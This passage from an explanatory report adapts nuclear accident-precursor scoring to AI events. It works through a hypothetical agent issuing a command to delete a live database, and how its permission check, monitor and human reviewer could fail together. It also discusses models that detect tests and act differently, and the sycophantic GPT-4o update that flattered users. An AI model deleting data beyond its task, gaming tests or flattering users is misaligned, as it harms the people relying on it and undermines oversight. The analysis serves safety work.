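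The evidence for these estimates is thin. Mengesha and colleagues had no direct count of bad conversations, so they multiplied the estimated number of conversations by the share of undesirable responses in OpenAI's own tests, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The estimated rate fell only because that share fell, so the result depends on how well OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations represent real ones. With rough allowances for error, the method gives "mitigating" a weight of 59 per cent, "escalating" 10 per cent and "unclassifiable" the remaining 31 per cent.

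Exposure is even harder to estimate for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Which small AI events are informative

The mining and refinery evidence suggests that a small event is informative about a large one if both start along the same path and only a few more steps would have led to the large one. Manuele, who rejects the pyramid, makes a similar exception for frequent accidents that involve a powerful source of energy, such as moving vehicles or electricity. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the energy source is what the system can change. A wrong command from an agent that can alter a live database deserves more attention than the same command from one that can only write drafts.

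| Frequent small event | Large event it could help predict | Large event on which it has little bearing |
|---|---|---|
| A permission check blocks an agent's attempt to delete live data | Loss of a company's records | A chatbot encourages self-harm |
| A pharmacist catches an AI system's wrong dose | A fatal overdose | A leak of patients' records |
| A lawyer finds an invented case in a draft | A court relies on a false citation | An agent shuts down a power supply |
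| A chatbot goes offline for an hour | An outage of an emergency service that depends on it | A model helps someone make a weapon |

Minor and serious AI events may share a cause even when the tasks are very different, because the same model can draft emails in one office and control equipment in another. In contrast, a worker tripping on the stairs and a valve sticking have little in common. If a model ignores an instruction not to touch certain files in a trivial task, it may have a general tendency to ignore such limits, which would matter much more where it controls equipment. Developers can investigate this by giving the model the same kind of instruction in a simulated high-stakes task and measuring how often it disobeys. Until they do, the trivial event is a reason to run the test, but not evidence of how often a serious one will happen.

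Some of the worst possible AI accidents have never happened, so nobody can calculate how many small events precede one. A long run of harmless events is also less reassuring than it looks if they all come from the same flaw. Ten thousand blocked deletions, for example, may show only that one safeguard works against one kind of command. For accidents that have never happened, it makes more sense to estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed, as nuclear regulators do for precursors, than to extrapolate from the number of small events.

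## How does nuclear safety decide that an event was a precursor?

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate how likely an event was to end in core damage, which happens when nuclear fuel overheats for lack of cooling. They normally call the event a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million. American power plants have had no core damage since 1979, so the NRC could learn almost nothing about whether plants are getting safer by counting accidents.

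The Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1978, a review group had recommended that the NRC analyse real events with the methods it already used for hypothetical accidents. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004), a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's volume on precursors, describes the early work. For the first report, which covered 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports and found 169 precursors.

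### From event reports to an event tree

By law, plants must report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the conditions of their licence. The NRC has inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". This gives analysts a far more complete record of small failures than press reports, which most counts of AI incidents rely on.

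Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory first check each report against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, a coolant leak or the failure of an emergency pump. According to the NRC, they drop about 85 per cent of reports at this stage. An analyst then looks at the rest and can often rule an event out with a quick calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. The remaining events get a detailed analysis, which a second analyst reviews. Since 2024, the plant's owner has also had 30 days to comment on every preliminary finding of a precursor.

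The detailed analysis uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event (a disturbance that the plant has to respond to) and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Each path through the tree ends with the core either safe or damaged, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. Other diagrams, called fault trees, show which combinations of broken parts and human errors would make each safeguard fail.

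Analysts then map the real event onto the tree. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008), they give anything that failed a failure probability of 1. Everything else keeps its ordinary failure probability, even equipment that worked during the event, because it could have failed. Analysts may not make the event worse than it was. If pump A broke, they cannot assume that the more important pump B broke instead, except in a side calculation.

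### When an initiating event occurred

For an initiating event, the measure is the conditional core damage probability, which takes the event and any accompanying failures as given.

Suppose a plant loses outside power. It has two backup trains, which are separate sets of emergency equipment, and either one can keep the core cool. Each train fails independently with probability 0.01. If both fail, operators try to restore power before the fuel overheats, and they fail with probability 0.1. The table shows the possible paths, first with both trains in working order and then with one already broken when the power goes out.

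| Path | Both trains in working order | One train already broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup train works | 0.9999 | 0.99 | Core safe |
| No train works, but operators restore power in time | 0.00009 | 0.009 | Core safe |
| No train works, and operators do not restore power in time | 0.00001 | 0.001 | Core damage |

With both trains in working order, the conditional probability is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

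or 1 in 100,000. With one train broken it is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The second event is 100 times as serious, even if the remaining train starts at once and the two events look identical from outside the plant.

### When equipment was broken but nothing else happened

If equipment was broken or unavailable and no initiating event occurred, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability:

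increase = probability with the equipment broken − normal probability over the same period.

Suppose a broken pump raises the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year, and it stays broken for 30 days. The increase is

0.0001 × 30/365 ≈ 0.000008,

or about 8 in a million, so the broken pump is a precursor. It would have reached one in a million after only four days.

Analysts also have to check whether anything else was broken at the same time, because assessing each fault separately can miss nearly all of the risk. The NRC gives the example of two pumps that were each out of action for three months, with an overlap of six weeks. If either fault alone raised the frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per year, but both together raised it by 1 in 1,000 per year, the six weeks of overlap would account for about 98 per cent of the total increase in risk.

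The 2008 method counts at most one year of a fault's duration, but many faults go unnoticed for much longer. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019), 90 of the precursors from 2009 to 2018 involved degraded equipment, and 26 per cent of those faults had existed for at least ten years. The limit makes sense for comparing annual risk, but it gives a fault present since the plant opened the same score as one that is a year old.

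### The thresholds

For both measures, the NRC calls an event a precursor at one in a million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" precursor at 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress. The power loss with one train broken would just qualify.

An extra rule for initiating events keeps routine reactor shutdowns off the list. For each plant, the NRC calculates the probability of core damage after a permanent loss of both the feedwater supply and the condenser, which normally remove heat. If that probability is above one in a million, the NRC uses it as the plant's threshold for initiating events.

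This rule can exclude an event that was more likely to lead to core damage than one it includes. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the conditional probability of core damage at 6 in a million. This was below Waterford's own threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not classified as a precursor. Four months later a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power, and that event was classified as a precursor even though its conditional probability of core damage was only 4 in a million.

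### The worst cases and the recent totals

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 has the highest score. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a room full of electrical cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Staff kept water in the reactors with pumps not meant for emergencies, and powered some of them through temporary connections made with cable from the warehouse. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015), a Union of Concerned Scientists article, reports that in 1982 the NRC estimated a 39 per cent chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment. The second-highest score, 30 per cent, is for an event at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. Faulty instruments showed that a steam generator had enough water, so operators were slow to add more, and it boiled dry.

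The February 2002 event at Davis-Besse in Ohio was of the other type, in which equipment is degraded but no initiating event occurs. Metal nozzles on top of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the vessel's lid had deteriorated. If the lid had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the systems for replacing it also had problems. Debris could have clogged the sump that collects spilled water for reuse, and the pumps that force water back into the reactor might have degraded. The NRC's estimate for all these faults together is 6 in 1,000.

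Davis-Besse is the most recent significant precursor on the NRC's July 2024 list. The list has 57 entries, including 41 from before 1980, 12 from the 1980s and three from the 1990s. Analysts found ten precursors in 2024, and the nine with a published score or risk band were all below 1 in 100,000. Significant precursors are supposed to appear in the NRC's annual list of abnormal occurrences. The *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists none from a commercial nuclear power plant, so there seems to have been no new significant precursor up to September 2025.

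Ordinary precursors have also become less common. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of them closely. Nine were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth precursor that no plant had described in an event report. The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, compared with 138 from 2009 to 2018. Annual totals are so small that they vary a lot by chance, so the rise from the two listed in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2019 Annual Report* (2020) to ten in 2024 does not show that plants became more dangerous. The NRC found no statistically significant trend over the decade.

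The share of reports that turn out to be precursors is even less informative because, as in hospitals, it depends on how many trivial events people report. Lochbaum points out that the number of reports plants filed fell from 3,861 in 1981 to 370 in fiscal 2013, mainly because the NRC stopped asking for trivial ones.

### What the plant model leaves out

A precursor's score is only as accurate as the model of the plant used to calculate it. In the power-loss example, the two backup trains fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that something disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the probability of core damage rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. The same event then counts as an important precursor instead of an ordinary one.

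The NRC's first models, according to Sattison, were generic event trees for the two main reactor designs, with only four initiating events. By the 1994 analyses there were 75 plant-specific models. Sattison advises against using the reports to work out how overall risk has changed, because the models, methods and selection rules all changed too. The NRC is more confident that safety has improved, although it concedes that its simpler early calculations may have overstated the risk of some events. Significant precursors fell from 41 before 1980 to one since 2000, a drop that is probably too large for changes in method to explain entirely.

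Some events do not fit the model. For 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically analyse or lacked the information to analyse. By 1997 there were no events in this second group. As of 2024, however, most models still did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, even though the most dangerous event on the list was such a fire. Analysts have to judge separately whether these hazards would push an event over the threshold.

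Human error is also hard to model. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC scored that event at 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as significant. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators did not realise it, and part of the core melted. The score may still have been right, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But the outcome at both plants depended heavily on how quickly people understood confusing instruments, which is much harder to estimate than how often a pump fails to start.

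### Credit for improvised recovery

Many events would look less serious if analysts assumed that staff would have repaired the broken equipment in time. The power loss with one train broken scores 1 in 1,000 if operators fail to restore power one time in ten. If they fail one time in 20, the score falls to 1 in 2,000 and the event no longer counts as significant. If they fail half the time, the score rises to 1 in 200. The NRC acknowledges "genuine differences in opinion" among analysts, operators and maintenance staff about how likely such repairs are to succeed.

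Plant owners can ask the NRC for credit for a recovery measure, but they must show that the equipment and written procedure existed at the time of the event, that operators had been trained, and that there was enough time to act. Analysts must also consider whether the measure would have diverted people from other repairs. Without these conditions, an owner could lower any score afterwards by describing a repair that nobody had planned.

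Browns Ferry shows why analysts should be cautious about giving credit for improvised repairs, even successful ones. As Lochbaum notes, nothing required the warehouse to stock spare cable, and nobody had tested the substitute pumps as thoroughly as the emergency ones. One mistake could have used up the little time the workers had. Giving the repairs full credit because they succeeded would be outcome bias.

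### Why the probabilities do not simply add up

The accident record from 1969 to 1979 gives only weak support for treating the sum of precursor scores as the number of accidents to expect. The scores of the 41 significant precursors from those years add up to about 1.0, and American power plants had one core damage accident in that period, at Three Mile Island, which is not among the 41. But Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco alone contribute 0.7 of the total, and a single accident is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

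Adding scores can also count the same risk twice. Suppose core damage occurs only if a plant loses outside power while its backup generator is broken. A group of plants runs for a combined 400 years. Each loses outside power once every 20 years on average, and each generator is broken 1 per cent of the time. There are two ways to estimate the number of accidents:

- Start from the 20 power losses. Each had a 1 in 100 chance of finding the generator broken, so the expected number of accidents is 0.2.
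- Start from the broken generators. If each breakdown lasts a month, there are 48, and each has a 1 in 240 chance of coinciding with a power loss. The expected number is again 0.2.

Both estimates are correct, but they describe the same accidents, so an analyst who treats all 68 events as precursors and adds their scores gets 0.4, twice the true figure. The NRC's data include both types of precursor. Of the 138 precursors from 2009 to 2018, 48 were initiating events and 90 were degraded conditions.

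The total can be unreliable even when there are many precursors, because their scores share assumptions. If the models assume that operators fail to restore power one time in ten, and they actually fail three times in ten, every score that depends on this figure is too low by a factor of three. Analysing another hundred power losses with the same models would not correct the error.

The NRC adds the scores in an index of average risk per plant, which is reasonable for comparing years as long as the methods stay the same. A simple count of precursors would be a poor measure of danger because their risks are so unequal. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

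### Where to draw the line

A lower threshold catches more warnings but creates more work. Sattison writes that a programme should be sensitive enough to recognise precursors without producing too many "false detects" of little interest. The NRC had no numerical threshold when it first analysed events from 1984 to 1986, so we can use those events to see which ones different thresholds would have kept.

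| Minimum probability of core damage | Events kept, 1984–1986 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63 |
| 1 in a million | 92 |
| No minimum | 145 |

A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would have left fewer than two events a year, too few to learn much from. The present threshold of one in a million would have removed 53 of the 145 events, but those 53 account for at most about 0.1 per cent of the total score. On these figures, one in a million is a sensible threshold.

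That conclusion assumes that the low scores are right, but an event may score low only because the model has no path from it to core damage. Analysts can also drop events before calculating a score. In the 1970s and 1980s, they usually dropped reports in which one backup train failed and another still worked. Later analyses showed that some failures of this kind score above one in a million, so the NRC thinks its counts for those decades are probably too low.

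Lochbaum doubts that the programme is worth the effort, calling it "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". He argues that by the time analysts finish, the plant and the rest of the industry have already made or planned the necessary repairs. The NRC has since become faster, and finished its analysis of the Waterford fire 15 weeks after the fire. But even a quick analysis may not change what a plant repairs, since engineers can usually see that a broken pump needs fixing without calculating anything.

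A better argument for the programme is that real events test the models the NRC uses for many other safety decisions. If a serious event does not fit on the event tree, the tree may be missing a path to core damage. In the 1990s, analysts also kept a list of "interesting" events, which were usually not precursors but involved unusual kinds of failure. Such a list preserves some warnings that a numerical threshold would discard.

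## Could AI events be given a similar probability threshold?

An analyst could already calculate something like the NRC's precursor score for some AI events, mostly those involving a narrow system that keeps good logs. A threshold needs four things, and most AI systems lack at least one of them:

1. a defined accident, such as core damage;
2. a model of the paths that lead to it;
3. a failure rate for each safeguard on those paths;
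4. an agreed cut-off.

### What exists so far

A company can define an accident for its own system, such as the loss of its customer database. Methods for modelling the paths to such an accident also exist. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses event trees and fault trees, much as nuclear engineers do. But few companies seem to have done this work thoroughly. Mylius found that the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method of identifying hazards.

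Failure rates are scarcer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. Its April 2026 version lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the unsolved problems, because many safeguards have no sustained record of use. Experts can estimate the missing numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert estimates, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

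*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI risk. It presents nine models, each for one kind of cyberattack, such as phishing by amateurs or ransomware against small businesses. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The team first estimated these quantities for a world without useful AI, then estimated how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task.

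Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for the ransomware model, each giving 50 per round. For the other eight models, a language model simulated the experts. The language model also made estimates for the ransomware model, and its probabilities differed from the experts' by only 6 per cent on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the two sets of estimates for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

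They also left the AI system's own safeguards out of their models. They assumed that attackers have full access to the system's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get around most protections. This assumption is reasonable for forecasting cybercrime, but a precursor score depends on how often those safeguards fail.

Forecasts like these start before anything has happened, whereas a precursor score starts from a real event. Converting one into the other is simple in principle. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest breaking a misuse scenario down like this:

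P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Made-up values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 give a forecast of 0.0005. If the developer then discovers that someone has misused the capability, the first two values become 1 and the probability of harm rises to 0.01. NRC analysts do the same when they give failed equipment a failure probability of 1.

Nobody has set a probability threshold for AI events like the one used in aviation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. It isn't obvious what would replace the flight hour for AI. The unit could be a conversation, a task or a single command, and one task may contain hundreds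 of commands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) leaves the acceptable level of risk to policymakers, since it depends on what a society is willing to tolerate.

### An agent that tries to delete a database

Suppose a company defines an accident as an AI agent deleting the live customer database, and an agent issues the command to do so. Three safeguards could still prevent the deletion. The permission check fails to block such a command with probability 0.05, a monitoring model misses it with probability 0.1, and a human reviewer approves it by mistake with probability 0.2. The table gives the probability of deletion once the agent has issued the command.

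| State of the safeguards | Calculation | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All three work as usual | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.001 |
| The permission check was off | 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The permission check was off, and the monitor shares the agent's blind spot | 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |

As in the nuclear method, a safeguard that worked during the event keeps its usual failure probability, so the event in the second row scores 0.02 even if the reviewer rejected the command.

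The company now needs a cut-off. The NRC's cut-off of one in a million would be useless here, since every attempt would count as a precursor. It would also be disproportionately low, because losing a database is much less serious than a reactor accident. A cut-off of 1 in 100 would exclude the first event and include the other two. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would exactly equal the first event's probability, so a tiny change in the estimate for the reviewer would decide whether that event counted as a precursor.

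The permission check could also be off for a while without any agent attempting a deletion. Suppose agents at this company attempt one every 50 weeks on average, and the check is off for two weeks. The expected number of attempts in that time is 0.04, and each is more likely to succeed than usual by 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. The increase in the probability of deletion is therefore

0.04 × 0.019 = 0.00076,

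or about 1 in 1,300. This calculation needs another figure, the rate of attempts, which the company can get only if it logs them.

### Safeguards that fail together

The 0.001 in the first row is correct only if the three safeguards fail independently. Otherwise, the second figure must be the probability that the monitor misses the command given that the permission check has failed, and the third must be the probability that the reviewer approves it given that both earlier safeguards have failed.

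AI safeguards are unusually likely to fail together. If a company builds its monitor on the same model as the agent, a misleading file name may cause both to make the same mistake. The reviewer may also see only the monitor's summary of the command. If relying on that summary raised the reviewer's error rate from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability in the last row would be 0.4 instead of 0.16.

An average failure rate can hide the problem. Suppose the company tests its monitor on 1,000 destructive commands. In 100 of them, the agent has made a mistake that the monitor is also prone to, and the monitor misses 80 of these. It misses only 20 of the other 900. Its overall miss rate is 100 in 1,000, the 0.1 in the table. But an agent that recognises a command as destructive will usually not issue it, so most attempts in real use may come from these shared mistakes, for which the miss rate is 0.8.

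Touzet and colleagues recommend two ways to represent such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect events, and each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. A copula is a function that combines the separate probabilities of several failures according to how strongly the failures are related. Either could include a shared blind spot, but someone would still have to measure how strong its effect is.

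The company could measure how often all three safeguards fail by testing them together. If they all fail in one attempt out of 1,000, then 10,000 simulated attempts would produce about ten deletions, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.0005 and 0.002. A human reviewer could not judge 10,000 commands with normal care, but the company could run the automated safeguards in bulk and give reviewers a sample of the commands that got past both. Much lower rates are harder to prove, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million attempts without a deletion.

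### Why measured failure rates go out of date

Unlike broken pumps, attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker's first 100 failures inform the 101st attempt. If each attempt had a fixed 0.001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10 per cent. If the chance per attempt started at 0.001 and doubled after every 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 46 per cent.

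Attackers also change their aims. Murray and colleagues describe how the ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. A model of ransomware attacks that treats encryption as a necessary step would leave out the attacks that only involve theft. Probability thresholds therefore suit an agent's accidental deletions much better than deliberate misuse.

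Even without attackers, AI systems change faster than failure records accumulate. Suppose a company sees ten dangerous commands a month and replaces its models every six weeks, so that it sees about 15 per version. If its monitor catches all 15, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The company can partly solve this by keeping a library of past attempts and replaying them whenever it changes a model.

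Wisakanto and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection: engineers can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts. They compare modelling one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This rules out calculating an agent's behaviour from its components, but evaluators could still treat the agent as a single component, measure how often it issues a destructive command, and test the safeguards around it separately.

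Those measurements assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Wisakanto and colleagues note that testers struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. A permission check is ordinary software that handles test and real commands in the same way, so its failure rate should be the same in real use. The monitor's failure rate might differ, because the monitor is also a model. The least reliable figure is how often the agent attempts a deletion, since an agent that recognises a test may avoid anything destructive. The company can compare the test results with its logs. If agents attempt two deletions per million tasks in tests and 12 in real use, the tests understate the rate by a factor of six.

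### Harms with no common end state

Nearly every serious reactor accident involves core damage, so the NRC can put all its events on one scale. The AI harms discussed so far include lost data, overdoses, self-harm and unfair hiring, and no single physical event is a step towards all of them. Some do not happen at a clear moment. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues do not claim that their approach works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

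Wisakanto and colleagues deal with this by grading severity separately from probability. Their scale has six levels, the lowest starting at one death or $10 million in damage and the highest at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. It also covers unemployment, environmental damage and social disorder. Putting such different harms on one scale requires a judgment about how they compare. The minimums equate one death with $10 million in damage at four of the levels, and with $1 million or less at the other two. An event that threatens both lives and property could therefore get a different grade depending on which harm the assessor considers first.

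Setting a separate threshold for each type of accident avoids these comparisons. A hospital could have one for fatal overdoses, and a software company could have another for lost databases, but nobody could then add up their precursors to get a national total like the NRC's.

### Whether rough numbers are enough

An analyst who can't defend an estimate of 0.02 may be able to defend a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands like this, most of them spanning a factor of ten, because they think exact figures for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. Their bands are for forecasts over a set period, but the same idea works for the deletion attempts. The event with the permission check off (0.02) and the one with the shared blind spot (0.16) fall into different bands, and both are above the ordinary attempt. The ordinary attempt, at 0.001, lies on the boundary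 between two bands, so borderline cases are still a problem.

The bands can also lose information when Wisakanto and colleagues combine probability and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. For damage between $10 million and $200 million, the two more serious deletion attempts are both level 4, although one is eight times as likely as the other to end in deletion.

Another option is to use the scores only to rank events. Murray and colleagues consider their results suitable for setting priorities, and a ranking can stay the same despite large errors in the scores. If the company has underestimated the reviewer's error rate by a factor of three, the probabilities in all three rows of the table are too low by that factor, but their order doesn't change.

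Errors that affect only some events are more dangerous because they can change the ranking. Suppose one attempt occurs while the reviewer is away and scores 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Another occurs with all three safeguards in place and scores 0.001. If the second attempt came from a mistake that the monitor shares, its true score is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.008, and it should have ranked higher than the first. The company should at least check for shared blind spots before relying on a ranking.

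### Methods that need no probability

The simplest substitute is to count the safeguards that were still working. A company might investigate every event in which only one was left. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine fixed requirements like this with probability estimates. But a count treats a weak safeguard the same as a strong one. With the permission check off, two safeguards remain whether or not the monitor shares the agent's blind spot, so the count is the same for the events that score 0.02 and 0.16.

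Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. If a model passes a certain level in tests of hacking ability, for example, the developer must add particular protections. These thresholds apply before anything has gone wrong, which is an advantage when the first accident could be catastrophic. However, they classify models rather than events, so they can't distinguish between the three rows of the deletion table, where the agent's capabilities are identical. Murray and colleagues add that a capability is only a source of risk, so a developer that measures only capabilities can't tell how much its protections reduce the danger.

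A trigger list names events that always require a closer look, such as an agent bypassing a permission check or an engineer finding a safeguard switched off. Some reporting schemes already use such lists, and the NRC starts with one before it calculates anything. But a list covers only the events its writers thought of. STPA, the hazard analysis method that Mylius applies to AI agents, can add to the list and doesn't need probabilities. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study a service's reliability. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

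The table shows which methods are practical today for five kinds of AI system. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

| AI system | Probability score | Count of safeguards | Capability threshold | Trigger list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing assistant in a hospital | Yes, for a defined accident such as a fatal overdose | Yes | Little use | Yes |
| Agent working inside one company | In rough bands, if the company repeats its tests for each new model | Yes | Little use for single events | Yes |
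| Public chatbot | For bad answers, but rarely for what users do next | Only for the developer's own filters | For the most dangerous subjects | Yes |
| Frontier model open to misuse by attackers | Only to rank scenarios | Yes, while the developer runs the model | Yes, already in use | Yes, while the developer runs the model |
| Open-weight model | No, because the developer has no logs | No, because users can remove the safeguards | Only before release | Only for events that outsiders report |

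Where several methods are practical, a company can use them in turn. It can use a trigger list to select events for review, count the remaining safeguards to identify the urgent ones, and have an analyst calculate a score for those few. For the deletion attempts, most of the work would be finding out whether the monitor and the agent make the same mistakes, because that changes the score by a factor of eight.

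## Are rollbacks, pulled releases and paused features near misses?

A rollback, pulled release or paused feature is a company's response to something, so it is not itself a near miss. Companies take these steps after people have been hurt, after a close call, or before any customer has used the product. They also take them to save money or avoid a lawsuit. Classifying the event requires finding out what had already happened when the company acted.

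The hospital in the dosing example might make the same decision to drop its assistant in four different cases. It could do so after an overdose has injured a patient (an AI incident), after wrong orders that hurt nobody (near misses), while the ward is using the assistant but before any wrong order (a hazardous situation), or before the ward switches it on (only a hazard).

### The GPT-4o rollback

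The best-documented example is OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for between three and five days.

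OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change and several others combined to reduce the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, even though each change looked beneficial alone.

Several safeguards could have stopped the release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI later described this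 decision as "the wrong call".

So one safeguard did pick something up, and the people in charge overruled it. OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy, but that alone would not have solved this problem. The company also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good.

### Whether the update hurt anyone

OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but did not state whether the update had harmed anyone. *ChatGPT cancels latest update after it became ‘dangerously sycophantic’* (Griffin, 2025) reports complaints that the chatbot would encourage people to stop important medical treatment. Such complaints show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether any patient followed the advice.

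There is stronger evidence that ChatGPT harmed people in 2025, but it is hard to connect to this update. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The investigation covered ChatGPT in general, and OpenAI's leaders had begun to receive worrying emails from users in March, a month before the update. One of the three who died, a teenager, died on 11 April, almost two weeks before the rollout started.

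The update is best recorded as an exposure with an unknown outcome. "Near miss" would imply that everyone was unharmed, which nobody can know. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. As an illustration, if 100 million of them used the update before the rollback and it persuaded one in a million to give up a treatment they needed, that would be 100 people around the world. Few of them would have reason to blame a software update that OpenAI had not announced.

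### Before and after the public is exposed

Exposure is clearer in Apple's case because the errors appeared on customers' phones. Apple used AI to summarize news alerts. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary, displayed under the BBC's name, which falsely stated that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. Another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. These events were AI incidents if reputational damage counts as harm, but near misses at most if only physical injury and property damage count.

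Microsoft acted earlier, postponing the general release of its Recall feature a few days before it was due to ship on new PCs in June 2024. Recall takes frequent pictures of a computer's screen so that the owner can search them later. Security researchers had examined early copies and found that Recall stored what it captured in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could easily copy. Microsoft released the feature in April 2025, encrypted and switched off by default. The weak storage was a hazard, but it never reached the general public.

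OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT produce explicit sexual content also ended before any exposure. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes warnings that failed age checks could let in millions of minors, and OpenAI delayed the feature. Later in March 2026 it suspended the plan indefinitely, after employees and investors raised concerns about social risks and the company's reputation, according to OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026). A feature that nobody has used can be an AI hazard under the OECD's definition if harm from it is plausible, but it is not a near miss because no event occurred. The same reasoning applies to public exposure to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*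 reports, although a model's behaviour during testing raises separate questions.

### Two withdrawals in July 2026

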